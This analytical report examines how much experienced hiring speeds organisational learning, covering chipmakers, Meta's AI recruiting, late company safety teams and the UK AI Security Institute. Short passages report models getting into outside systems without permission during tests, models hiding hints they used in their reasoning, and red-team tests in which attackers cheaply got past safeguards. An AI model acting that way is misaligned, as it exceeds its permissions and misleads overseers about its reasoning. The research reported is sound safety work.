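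The advantage of having few habits probably won't last. As the team writes tools and procedures that suit each other, its internal fit rises, and later recruits may meet the resistance that early ones avoided. Slavova and colleagues recommend recruiting steadily over many years, and Pham and colleagues' findings on conflicting advice are a reason not to hire everyone at once. A team with an urgent deadline, such as the Frontier AI Taskforce before its summit, may still have to hire everyone at once and settle the disagreements later.

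## How many years of learning-by-doing can hiring save?

An organisation that hires experienced people in a hurry hopes to skip years of practice. None of the studies of inventors, surgeons or analysts measured how many years such hiring saves. The learning curve helps identify what the saving depends on, and a few companies that caught up with their rivals provide a rough check.

### A head start on the learning curve

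The curve for airframes can describe any task that gets cheaper with practice:

cost = c₁ · n⁻ᵇ

Here n counts the units completed, which could be aircraft, batches of chips or full rounds of tests on new AI models. As before, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b is about 0.32, so the cost of each new unit falls by 20% every time n doubles.

This toy calculation uses invented numbers. A rival with 64 units of experience has doubled its experience six times since its first unit, so its cost has fallen to 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the original. A newcomer that has completed one unit pays about 3.8 times as much as the rival. If the newcomer hires people who raise its experience to a share s of the rival's, its cost falls to s⁻ᵇ times the rival's. The last column of the table assumes that, without hiring, the newcomer would complete one unit a month.

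| Newcomer's experience | Cost (rival = 1) | Share of the cost gap closed | Months of practice saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (no hiring) | 3.8 | 0% | 0 |
| A tenth of the rival's | 2.1 | 61% | 5 |
| Half of the rival's | 1.25 | 91% | 31 |
| All of the rival's | 1 | 100% | 63 |

Even a small transfer of experience closes most of the cost gap, but it saves much less of the time needed to catch up. A newcomer that gains a tenth of its rival's experience by hiring saves about five of the 63 months it needs to catch up. The first lessons cut costs the most and are also the quickest to learn. An employer that looks only at its costs may therefore think a few recruits have saved it years, when they have saved it a few months in which its costs would have been very high.

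Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the job. A company can still sell a product that costs 25% more to make, though at a lower profit. But a testing team that takes twice as long as an experienced one may finish after the model is on sale.

The calculation probably overstates what hiring saves, because it treats all experience as something recruits can bring with them, including what a factory has built into its tools and layout. Ten recruits who learned the same lessons at the same firm also bring much less than ten times as much as one. Meanwhile, the rival keeps gaining experience, and its cost has fallen by another fifth by the time it has completed 128 units.

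### When experience fades

Organisations lose experience when people leave and procedures fall out of use, which researchers call organisational forgetting. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) estimated that Lockheed lost about 39% of its production experience in a year when building the L-1011 TriStar airliner, or close to 4% a month (0.96¹² ≈ 0.61). At that rate, about 38% of the experience remains after two years.

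Forgetting changes the toy calculation considerably. Suppose everyone forgets 4% a month, and the rival practises just enough to stay at 64 units. The table gives the newcomer's cost as a multiple of the rival's.

| | Hired half the rival's experience, no new practice | Hired half, completes one unit a month | Hired nobody, completes one unit a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.8 |
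| After one year | 1.46 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| After two years | 1.71 | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| In the long run | keeps rising | 1.35 | 1.35 |

In this model, a newcomer that completes one unit a month ends up with 25 units of experience whether or not it hires anyone, because at that level it forgets one unit a month, as much as it gains. Hiring makes a great difference in the first two years, but the final level depends on how much the newcomer practises.

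Real rates of forgetting are uncertain. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) estimated that American shipyards in the Second World War lost roughly a quarter of their experience every month. At that rate, a newcomer that hired half the rival's experience and then did nothing with it would be back to one unit within a year. But other researchers doubt that firms forget so much. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes work on aircraft manufacturing by Kleiner and colleagues, who used more detailed data and a fuller model of production. They argue that simpler explanations can account for the productivity losses that earlier researchers attributed to forgetting. For example, a factory might redesign its product just as orders fall, and a researcher who overlooked the redesign would mistake the extra work for lost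 skill.

Knowledge can also go out of date while everybody still remembers it. This is probably the larger problem in AI, where someone who left a frontier lab two years ago knows how to train and test the models of that time. But obsolescence also reduces the rival's lead. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, point out that the faster know-how loses its value, the less a firm benefits from having accumulated a lot of it. A fast-moving field should therefore be easier to enter by hiring, but the newcomer has to keep learning or hiring to stay there.

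### Time that money can't replace

Dierickx and Cool also argue against expecting much from hiring. They tell a story about an American who asks an English lord how he got such a gorgeous lawn. The lord explains that it takes good soil, good seed, and five centuries of watering and mowing.

Dierickx and Cool call the underlying problem time compression diseconomies, meaning that the same total effort achieves less when an organisation squeezes it into a shorter time. Students on a one-year MBA may learn less than students on a two-year course, even if the school doubles everything except the time. Studies they cite from the 1960s found that a firm spending steadily on research gains more know-how than one that spends twice as much for half as long.

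A formula with diminishing returns to people, but not to time, illustrates the effect:

know-how = years · √people

Suppose a team's know-how equals the years it works multiplied by the square root of its size. The square root is an arbitrary choice. Ten people working for 15 years and 150 people working for one year both put in 150 person-years, but under this formula the first team produces about 47 units of know-how and the second about 12. The 150 years of experience that the Frontier AI Taskforce reported were also a total across many parallel careers, not 150 years of one team's work.

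An organisation that hires a researcher with five years' experience at a frontier lab doesn't have to wait five years for that experience. It still has to wait for anything that develops only among its own people, or between them and outsiders, such as team-specific capital or a customer's trust. Dierickx and Cool ask whether a business school known for its teaching could buy a reputation for research, and clearly think it could not. But such a school would presumably begin by hiring well-known researchers, and that might shorten the wait.

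Barney, whose theory Dierickx and Cool were criticising, had argued that firms rarely profit from resources they buy, because the price rises to match what the resource is worth. A firm profits only if it knows something other buyers don't, or is lucky. In *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (1989), Barney replied that abilities built up over time extend this theory rather than limit it. The theory implies that a company in a bidding war for a recruit might save three years of learning but pay exactly what those years are worth to it. That matters less to an employer that needs the work done and isn't trying to profit from it.

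A latecomer may also manage without the slow-growing ability. Xerox had a large network of engineers who serviced its photocopiers, and a competitor would have needed years to build another. Canon designed copiers that needed less servicing, which made part of the network obsolete. Dierickx and Cool add that many abilities do not suffer from time compression, so evidence is needed to show whether a particular ability does.

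### How Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers caught up

Chipmaking is a useful test because each generation of chips can be dated. In 1983 Samsung entered the market for DRAMs, the memory chips in most computers, with no experience of making them. American and Japanese competitors predicted it would need more than three years to produce a 64K DRAM, which holds about 64,000 bits. Samsung's laboratory in Silicon Valley, staffed largely by engineers from American chip firms, mastered the design and the production process in six months.

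At face value, Samsung saved more than two and a half years. Song and colleagues, who combined interviews in Korea and Taiwan with earlier research, report that Samsung then took ten months to develop its own design for the next generation, the 256K. That design was better than the one Samsung had licensed. Hiring helped Samsung start quickly, but it still took 11 years from its entry to become the first company in the world to develop a new generation, the 256M DRAM, in 1994.

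Samsung relied on outside technology as well as recruits for its first chip. It licensed the 64K design from Micron, a young American firm that needed the money, after NEC, Toshiba, Texas Instruments and Intel had refused. Micron was reluctant to reveal the know-how behind the design, so the recruited engineers were probably most useful there. Korean chip firms signed 101 licensing agreements between 1983 and 1988. Samsung also bought new sizes of production equipment before anyone else did, and the manufacturers gave it full technical support because they wanted to prove their machines worked.

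Some recruits earned three or four times as much as the Korean firms' own chief executives. At its peak Samsung's American laboratory employed 260 local engineers, and Hyundai's employed 430. Many were Koreans who had gone to the United States for graduate degrees and stayed because Korea had little work for them. Opening laboratories in Silicon Valley let the firms hire people who didn't want to move back, and let engineers from Korea work alongside them. The research on inventors found this arrangement the most favourable to learning.

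Samsung built up its own research at the same time. In 1987 it spent 12.6% of its sales on research and employed 966 researchers, only 20 of whom had doctorates. An internal document from 1989 lists 36 leaders of development teams:

| Background of Samsung's team leaders, 1989 | Number |
|---|---|
| Had worked abroad | 14 |
| Had a graduate degree from an American university but had not worked for an American company | 14 |
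| Had neither studied nor worked abroad | 8 |

Even after six years, people with foreign training or experience led most of Samsung's teams. Song and colleagues report that the share led by such people later fell as Samsung promoted engineers trained in Korea. This fall is better evidence of organisational learning than how quickly Samsung developed its first chip, because the company kept its position while depending less on people who had learned abroad.

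Song and colleagues' patent test supports a narrower claim, that the engineers they studied kept using what they had learned at their old employers. The 28 engineers they traced from the United States to Korea and Taiwan filed 82 patents after moving, which cited 572 earlier ones. The engineers' old employers owned 8.4% of the cited patents, compared with 3.5% of the control patents. However, the 82 patents were the engineers' own, so they don't show that their new colleagues learned anything. They are also too few to explain the catch-up, since Korea and Taiwan received 653 American semiconductor patents in 1997 alone.

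In Taiwan, by contrast, the government did much of the early work. In 1973 it founded a research institute that licensed foreign technology, learned to use it and then spun off whole projects as companies, including TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company). The institute gave these companies staff, equipment and technology together, so they avoided many of the losses that a recruit suffers when moving alone.

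The government also built a science park at Hsinchu to attract engineers back from America, with bilingual schools for their children. More than 3,000 had come to work there by 1998, and returnees had founded 109 of the park's 222 Taiwanese companies. One returnee was Morris Chang, a former senior vice president of Texas Instruments, who led the institute before founding TSMC in 1987. Taiwan ranked second in the world in chip design by 1999, about 25 years after it began.

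These histories can't separate the effect of hiring from the effects of licences, government support and heavy spending, because the successful firms had most of them at once. Song and colleagues do not describe a company that spent as much as Samsung but hired nobody from abroad, or one that hired the same engineers but did no research of its own. They think the returnees' contribution depended on the firms' early investment in research, which is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity.

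### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

TSMC later lost one of its own leading engineers to Samsung. Liang Mong-song had worked there for 17 years and held patents on FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that gives better control of the current. In 2006 he missed a promotion and moved to a project he considered second-rate. Chen (2015), in *The Liang Mong-song Story*, a magazine article that draws on confidential court judgments, traces what happened next:

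- **2009:** Liang left TSMC and began teaching at Sungkyunkwan University, which belongs to the Samsung group.
- **July 2011:** he became chief technology officer of the Samsung division that makes processors. Five former TSMC colleagues also went to Samsung.
- **December 2014:** Samsung started mass production of 14-nanometre FinFET chips. TSMC expected to start making its equivalent, which it called 16-nanometre, in the second half of 2015.

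Less than three and a half years after Liang formally joined, Samsung was at least six months ahead of TSMC. It was the first time in more than a decade that TSMC had trailed an Asian competitor in this kind of technology. One brokerage expected the delay to cost TSMC over $1 billion in Apple orders.

TSMC sued Liang in 2011, alleging that he had given its trade secrets to Samsung. Outside experts working for TSMC examined several generations of chips under electron microscopes. Samsung's 65-nanometre chips resembled those of IBM, from which Samsung had got its technology. The next three generations looked more and more like TSMC's, and the experts listed seven important parts of the process that were nearly identical.

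TSMC had an interest in this conclusion, and companies can arrive at similar chips in other ways. A competitor can cut a chip open and study its structure, as TSMC's experts did, although that doesn't reveal every step needed to make it. The five colleagues may have contributed as much as Liang. Samsung had also been making advanced chips for nearly thirty years, so it had the engineers and factories to use whatever the recruits brought, and star analysts did best in similar conditions.

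The courts restricted Liang but did not measure what Samsung had gained. At first the judges allowed him to work for Samsung, because his agreement not to join a competitor had expired in February 2011, but ordered him not to disclose TSMC's secrets. TSMC appealed with new evidence about his teaching. He had spent 340 of 630 days in South Korea to teach one course of three hours a week, and his ten students were experienced Samsung employees. If he taught them anything TSMC had developed, Samsung's staff started learning from him two years before it hired him.

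In May 2014 the appeal court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the ban in August 2015, as TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) reports. It was the first time a Taiwanese court had kept an executive from working for a competitor after a non-compete agreement had run out. By the time of the Supreme Court's ruling, Samsung had been producing the new chips for eight months.

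Liang moved again in October 2017, to become joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC began volume production of 14-nanometre chips in late 2019. In a resignation letter that became public in December 2020, Liang wrote that his team of more than 2,000 engineers had gone from 28 to 7 nanometres in three years, and that most companies would have needed over ten. (He stayed after all.)

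That is a direct estimate of the years saved, but it comes from the person with the strongest reason to overstate it. SMIC had large state-backed investment, and it reached 14 nanometres five years after Samsung, when the technology was well established. A company that follows others can learn faster even without a famous recruit, because it already knows which approach works.

An earlier episode at SMIC suggests that copying a leader isn't enough to keep up with it. In the mid-2000s TSMC took SMIC's chips apart, found them nearly identical to its own and suspected a former executive. TSMC sued and won, and Chen wrote in 2015 that SMIC had not threatened it since. The lawsuit may explain some of that, but SMIC would also have had to develop each later generation without TSMC's help.

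### Meta's attempt to catch up in AI

Meta is a recent test in AI. It had been training language models for years, but its Llama 4 models of April 2025 disappointed. That summer it created a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and recruited heavily from competitors. In a memo on 30 June 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named 11 recruits, most of them from OpenAI and others from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Alexandr Wang came from Scale AI, which prepares training data, to lead the unit, as part of a deal in which Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale.

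The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about nine months after the memo. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, gave it 52 on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Gizmodo's *Meta's First AI Model From Its Superintelligence Lab Doesn't Exactly Spark Joy* was less favourable, noting that the model did not compete for first place in most categories.

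Later models did better against the competition. In July an updated version scored 51, level with GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less*. The update had gained eight points yet scored lower than the original had in April, so the index must have been rescaled in between, which makes positions on a given date more informative than scores. In September Muse Spark 1.3 came third, behind two Claude models, though only Meta's partners could use it, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). In October Muse Wonder Full scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and three above GPT-6 Astra, as Alex Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*.

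In Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Meta's small November model matched the overall score of Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task, but its results on individual tests were uneven. It beat Haiku on one coding test (40.9% against 32.8%) and trailed it on another (27.2% against 34.9%). It answered only 21% of factual questions correctly, against 35% for Haiku, mostly because it declined to answer nearly two-thirds of them.

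This looks like a fast recovery, and the recruits probably contributed, but Meta also bought a great deal of equipment. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, describes billions of dollars spent on staffing and equipping the unit. Meta planned capital spending of between $115 billion and $135 billion for 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here and it's closed source*. More computing power usually produces better models, whoever trains them. But Meta had also spent heavily on computing before Llama 4, so money alone had not been enough. A fair test would compare the old and new teams on the same budget.

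Meta's nine months and Samsung's 11 years also measure different things. Samsung started with no experience of memory chips and ended as the first to develop a new generation. Meta already had data centres, experienced engineers and several generations of models, and its first new model came fourth. In the toy calculation, Meta started well above one unit. Its recruits had to supply only the frontier labs' experience that it lacked, and Meta was already equipped to use it.

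None of the scores show whether Meta's existing staff learned from the recruits. Gizmodo reports considerable staff turnover during the overhaul, so Meta may have replaced some of the people who could have learned. It was still recruiting from its competitors more than a year later. In August 2026 it hired the researcher Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI in 2024 for another start-up and returned to OpenAI earlier in 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). He had worked at OpenAI within the previous few months, so his knowledge of its methods was presumably more up to date than that of the people Meta had hired from there in 2025.

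## How far can a late-founded company safety team get by hiring?

Meta's hiring in 2025 was meant to make its models more capable. It has since agreed to form a team by the end of 2026 that monitors whether they are safe. The promise comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Meta signed on 29 September 2026 along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, and xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what each company should have:

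1. controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and after release
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
3. an external auditor
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

The accord had no dates, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the White House published deadlines on 3 December. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls a month later.

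A company can announce a team within four weeks, but recruits need longer than that to get to know its models. The commitment is voluntary and, as Stan lists it, includes no minimum size or experience, so a company could meet it by giving some existing staff a new title.

The internal team's job is to check safeguards. This takes similar skills to building them, but people who do both will be assessing their own work. A company with few safety staff may therefore have to recruit for both jobs at once.

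### Which companies are starting late?

OpenAI has had safety researchers for most of its history. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), Paul Christiano worked there from 2017 to 2021 and led its research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also employed safety researchers for years. To meet the deadline, these companies mainly need to organise people they already have.

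Established teams lose people too. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly about to leave, and an executive in charge of both research and safety was to take over (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). But a new leader there inherits a working team, with its tools and records of earlier models.

The other three companies have also done some safety work. Nvidia mainly sells chips, but it also trains models, and since 2023 it has offered NeMo Guardrails, free software that limits what a chatbot will discuss. It is unclear how useful that experience is for monitoring a frontier model, or whom Nvidia will recruit to do it. Meta released a model for filtering harmful requests in 2023 and published a framework for managing the risks of its most capable models in February 2025. xAI had a safety team and lost much of it. So these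 companies are late only compared with the other three, and they need different things from their recruits.

### Meta's recruits from Virtue AI

In June 2026 Meta Superintelligence Labs hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, along with other members of its team. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) describes the start-up's products as security tools for businesses, including automated red teaming, in which software attacks an AI system to find its weaknesses, and guardrails that operate while the system is in use. Axios also quotes a Meta memo that called it foundational to keep the company's products and agents "safe, reliable, and trustworthy".

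These skills should transfer fairly well. A firm that sells security tools to many customers can't depend much on any one customer's systems, so its staff probably resemble the Wall Street analysts with general skills, whose performance fell least when they changed banks. The recruits also came as a group, so they kept some of what they had learned about working together.

But Meta then split them up. Li and Song report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, while Koyejo reports to Rob Fergus, who runs Meta's fundamental research lab. If their daily work is separate too, they will lose some of the advantage of moving together. More of Meta's existing staff will get the chance to work with one of them, though, and studies of inventors suggest that colleagues learn this way.

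Virtue AI was not a frontier lab, so hiring its staff did not give Meta a competitor's routine for testing a model throughout its training. Meta has to develop such a routine itself or hire people from elsewhere who know it.

It is too early to judge the results. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*), the recruits had been there for a few weeks at most. They had more time to influence the models that Meta released from September onwards. But the scores that show those models catching up measure capability, and no outcome data show whether the recruits made the models safer.

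### xAI after its safety staff left

Norman Mu, who led xAI's work on safety training, wrote in a farewell post that the team had produced the company's first risk management framework, first model cards (reports on a model's tests and limits) and first several rounds of safety training. The heads of product safety and of model behaviour left at around the same time. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure on 10 February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

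A former employee told The Verge that "safety is a dead org at xAI", as *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* recounts, and the company's new organisation chart had no safety team. Another said that Elon Musk, who runs the company, saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The organisation chart supports part of their account, though anonymous former staff may have grievances.

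Musk replied that safety was everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). He has a point, since engineers who build a product can often fix a problem sooner than a separate team can. OpenAI also put research and safety under one executive. But if checking the safeguards is everyone's job, no specific person has to do it when a release is running late. By signing the accord, Musk agreed that a specific team should check them.

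The departures came around the time of xAI's worst known safety failure. Grok produced over a million sexualised images, some of them manipulated pictures of minors, according to OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026). It is unclear whether the loss of safety staff contributed, because accounts differ on the order of events. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* puts three of the departures in the weeks before the scandal, while other accounts put them in February, after it had begun. If managers were already weakening the safeguards, that could explain both the images and the resignations.

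A lawsuit alleges that the conflict began earlier. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says the company fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that Kim now runs an AI safety think tank. If the allegation is true, xAI already employed someone who knew about the problems, and recruiting more experts would not have helped much unless its leaders listened to them.

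xAI has since tried to recruit, but little is public about whom it hired or where they came from. *Member of Technical Staff*, one of its job advertisements, sought a safety engineer for Imagine, Grok's image and video generator. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Alignment)* has closed, which could mean that somebody got the job or that xAI dropped it.

Two later results give mixed evidence. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). In September, xAI's parent company released Grok 4.7 with new safeguards and announced record scores on two benchmarks that measure how well models block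 malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026).

xAI may have improved its safeguards quickly, either through new recruits or through engineers elsewhere in the company. But a model can refuse most malicious requests and still give way to an attacker who keeps rephrasing them. Running FAR.AI's test on Grok 4.7 would be a better way to find out.

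xAI's experience is also a rare test of whether an organisation keeps an ability after the experts leave. The framework and the model cards remained as documents. Somebody still has to run the tests they describe, and the evidence from July suggests that having a framework did not give xAI strong safeguards.

### Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic

Jan Leike changed companies under much better conditions. He had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Curry's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* lists him among the senior people who left after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic later that month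 to lead similar research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August and stayed about six months.

Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic in 2021, so Leike had much in common with his new colleagues. The company also had safety researchers, its own models to study and a published policy on the safeguards that more capable models would need. In the analyst studies, performance fell least among people who moved to a well-equipped employer to strengthen an existing activity.

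Leike and Schulman worked with Anthropic's existing staff on a 2025 study of whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models hints and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it. Leike also contributed to constitutional classifiers, filters trained on examples that a model generates from written rules. In Anthropic's tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

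These results show that the recruits remained productive, but not how much they added, since dozens of people worked on the filters and Anthropic would have done safety research without Leike. A company that starts a safety team late can learn more from his complaint about OpenAI. He had the same skills there as at Anthropic, but by his own account his team had not always been given the computing power to use them.

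### What recruits bring and what the company has to provide

The best argument for hiring is that a new team doesn't have to invent its methods. The minimum standard for safeguards that FAR.AI published with its test results consists entirely of defences that AI developers already use. Experienced recruits can also save time because they know which tests find serious problems and which mostly produce paperwork. The first lessons on a learning curve bring the largest improvements, so a few good recruits could remove many of the obvious weaknesses within months.

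Safety differs from aircraft costs in that closing most of the gap may not be enough, because an attacker needs only one weakness. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If the safeguard blocks 99.9%, the chance falls to about 10%. The last improvements therefore matter a great deal, and they usually take the most practice.

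Sceptics can also point out that a safety team needs three things that recruits can't bring with them:

- **Access.** The team has to test a model early enough for the developers to change it.
- **Authority.** Somebody has to be able to delay a release. The accord's board committee could help by giving the team a way to report problems to people above the managers responsible for the release. OpenAI's foundation already has such a committee, and Christiano joined it in September 2026.
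- **A record of the company's own failures.** Recruits have to learn from existing staff how the new employer's models go wrong. Meta has several generations of models to learn from, while xAI has lost some of the people who knew its early ones best.

Hiring therefore seems likely to help most with protection against misuse, where the defences are well known and outsiders can test them. It seems likely to help less with deciding whether a model is safe to release, because that depends on access and authority as much as on skill.

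Google has had safety researchers for far longer than xAI, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed FAR.AI's test for under $300. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been out since at least April, so comparing it with newer models may be a little unfair. Still, its failure suggests that a company's willingness to use known defences can matter more than how long it has had a safety team.

### Judging a new safety team

Outsiders can't watch a safety team at work, so they have to judge it by what the company publishes and what happens to its models.

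| Output | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company has decided which risks to test for and how to respond | A company can copy a framework and not follow it |
| Tests before release | The team sees the model in time to act | The company may choose easy tests or publish only good results |
| System card or model card | Readers can compare each model with the last | A longer report may describe no better testing |
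| Outside grading | Independent experts judge several companies by the same criteria | Grades depend partly on how much a company discloses |
| Incidents | Safeguards work, or fail, in practice | A better team may find and report more of them |
| Releases the team delayed or changed | The team has real authority | Most such decisions stay private |

The best-known outside grading is the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Seven experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition, and Anthropic led in five of six areas, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Anthropic led only relative to the other companies, since the index found that the whole industry was failing to address existential threats, according to Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026).

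That edition appeared about two weeks after the news of Meta's Virtue AI hires, so it is a convenient baseline for judging their effect. A better grade in 2027 would not be enough to show that the recruits caused the improvement, because Meta had already risen from an F in December 2024 to a D in July 2025, long before they arrived. A fairer test would compare any further rise with the change at other companies over the same period, as Singh and Agrawal did with patents.

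Incident counts are even harder to interpret. Suppose a company has ten incidents a year, notices two and reports both. A new team halves the real number to five but notices and reports four. The team has made the company safer, yet the reported number has doubled. Anthropic, which had the highest grade, has reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without permission during tests. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. These reports could reflect poorly isolated tests, careful monitoring or both.

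A year without a serious incident is weak evidence that a new safety team is working. If a company releases four models a year and the team cuts the chance of a serious incident from 20% to 10% per release, the chance of a year with no incident rises from 41% to 66%. A clean year is then only 1.6 times as likely with the team as without it, and it would take six clean years in a row to raise that ratio to about 17. Repeating the same outside tests on each new model would show much sooner whether the team is helping.

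## How far have government institutes got by hiring from frontier labs?

Unlike a company that founds a safety team late, a government institute has no models of its own to study. It needs companies' permission to test theirs, as well as staff who know how. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that governments had to develop their own technical expertise, and the UK government started by recruiting people who already had it.

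### Who joined AISI

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (now AISI) in November 2023. By the following February it had 23 technical researchers, according to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). It had also recruited two senior people from frontier labs: Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind. Hogarth recalled that when hiring began in July 2023, one candidate doubted that the government would ever hire someone like Irving.

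Hogarth was still counting years of experience, and the total rose from 150 in November to 168 in January despite two staffing changes. David Krueger, an academic who had helped set up the Taskforce, returned to his university work after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, agreed to collaborate in other ways instead. In May 2024 Hogarth stopped giving the total and listed what AISI had produced.

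By the time of its *Fourth progress report* (2024), the AI Security Institute had over 30 technical researchers. According to the report, the AI agents they had built ranked among the top three entries on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants. This is some of the best early evidence that the recruits performed well in their new jobs, because teams from elsewhere took the same test. By November 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

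Pay limits whom the AI Security Institute (AISI) can recruit. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. One advertisement for the director's job, AISI's *Director AISI*, offered only £100,000 to £162,500.

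The ceiling doesn't come from a lack of money. AISI has £66 million a year, and paying 100 people £145,000 each would take £14.5 million of it, before pensions and taxes. But ten people at £2 million each would cost £20 million, and no government is likely to pay civil servants that much. Some of those who accept the lower pay call their time in government a "tour of duty".

The civil service's hiring rules were another obstacle. Departments normally have to fill jobs through open competition, but the experts AISI wanted were used to a different kind of recruitment. In 2024 AISI asked the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, for help, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The law allows temporary exceptions for urgent or highly specialist work. The Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025)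 lists AISI's head of testing as one such exception, with a 24-month appointment.

### What AISI had to build

AISI's recruits brought no ready-made tests. According to Ilott and Leung in *Our First Year* (2024), there was "no playbook" for such an institute, and its first sets of tests took thousands of hours to build. Some are automated and put hundreds of questions to a model. In others, specialists in a threat such as biological weapons probe the model by hand, or novices attempt a harmful task so that researchers can measure how much the model helps them. AISI tested 16 models in its first year.

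AISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, software that it released free in spring 2024, at about the time Irving took up his post. Inspect gives a model a task, scores the result and logs what the model did, so that staff can repeat the test on another company's model and compare the two. J. J. Allaire, who created Inspect, AISI's best-known product, had not worked at a frontier lab. He had founded RStudio, a company that makes software for statisticians.

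Outside testers have since adopted Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried it for three months, then abandoned its own software because it would have needed months to build some of Inspect's features itself. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. AISI chose which users to quote, but Apollo probably found Inspect better than its own software, since it switched.

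Inspect turned out to be only part of what a testing team needs. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* (June 2026) describes four other layers:

- sealed environments in which staff can run untrusted code
- a system that records staff's use of the companies' models and controls the cost
- the computers, data and tools that researchers work with every day
- supercomputing for hosting the largest models whose developers have published them.

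AISI spent two years building this testing infrastructure. According to the announcement, every team that attempts serious testing develops much of the same infrastructure from scratch, and few document it. Recruits from frontier labs had presumably used similar systems but had to leave them behind. A newer institute can now copy AISI's design and much of its code, so it may need fewer recruits from the labs than AISI did.

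AISI's test records are harder to copy. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). By comparing results from successive models, its staff could estimate that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete by themselves has been doubling every few months. A recruit from OpenAI might remember how OpenAI's models had done on its own tests, but wouldn't have comparable results for Anthropic's or Google's models. AISI also couldn't have gathered two years of results any faster by hiring more people, because it had to wait for the companies to produce the models.

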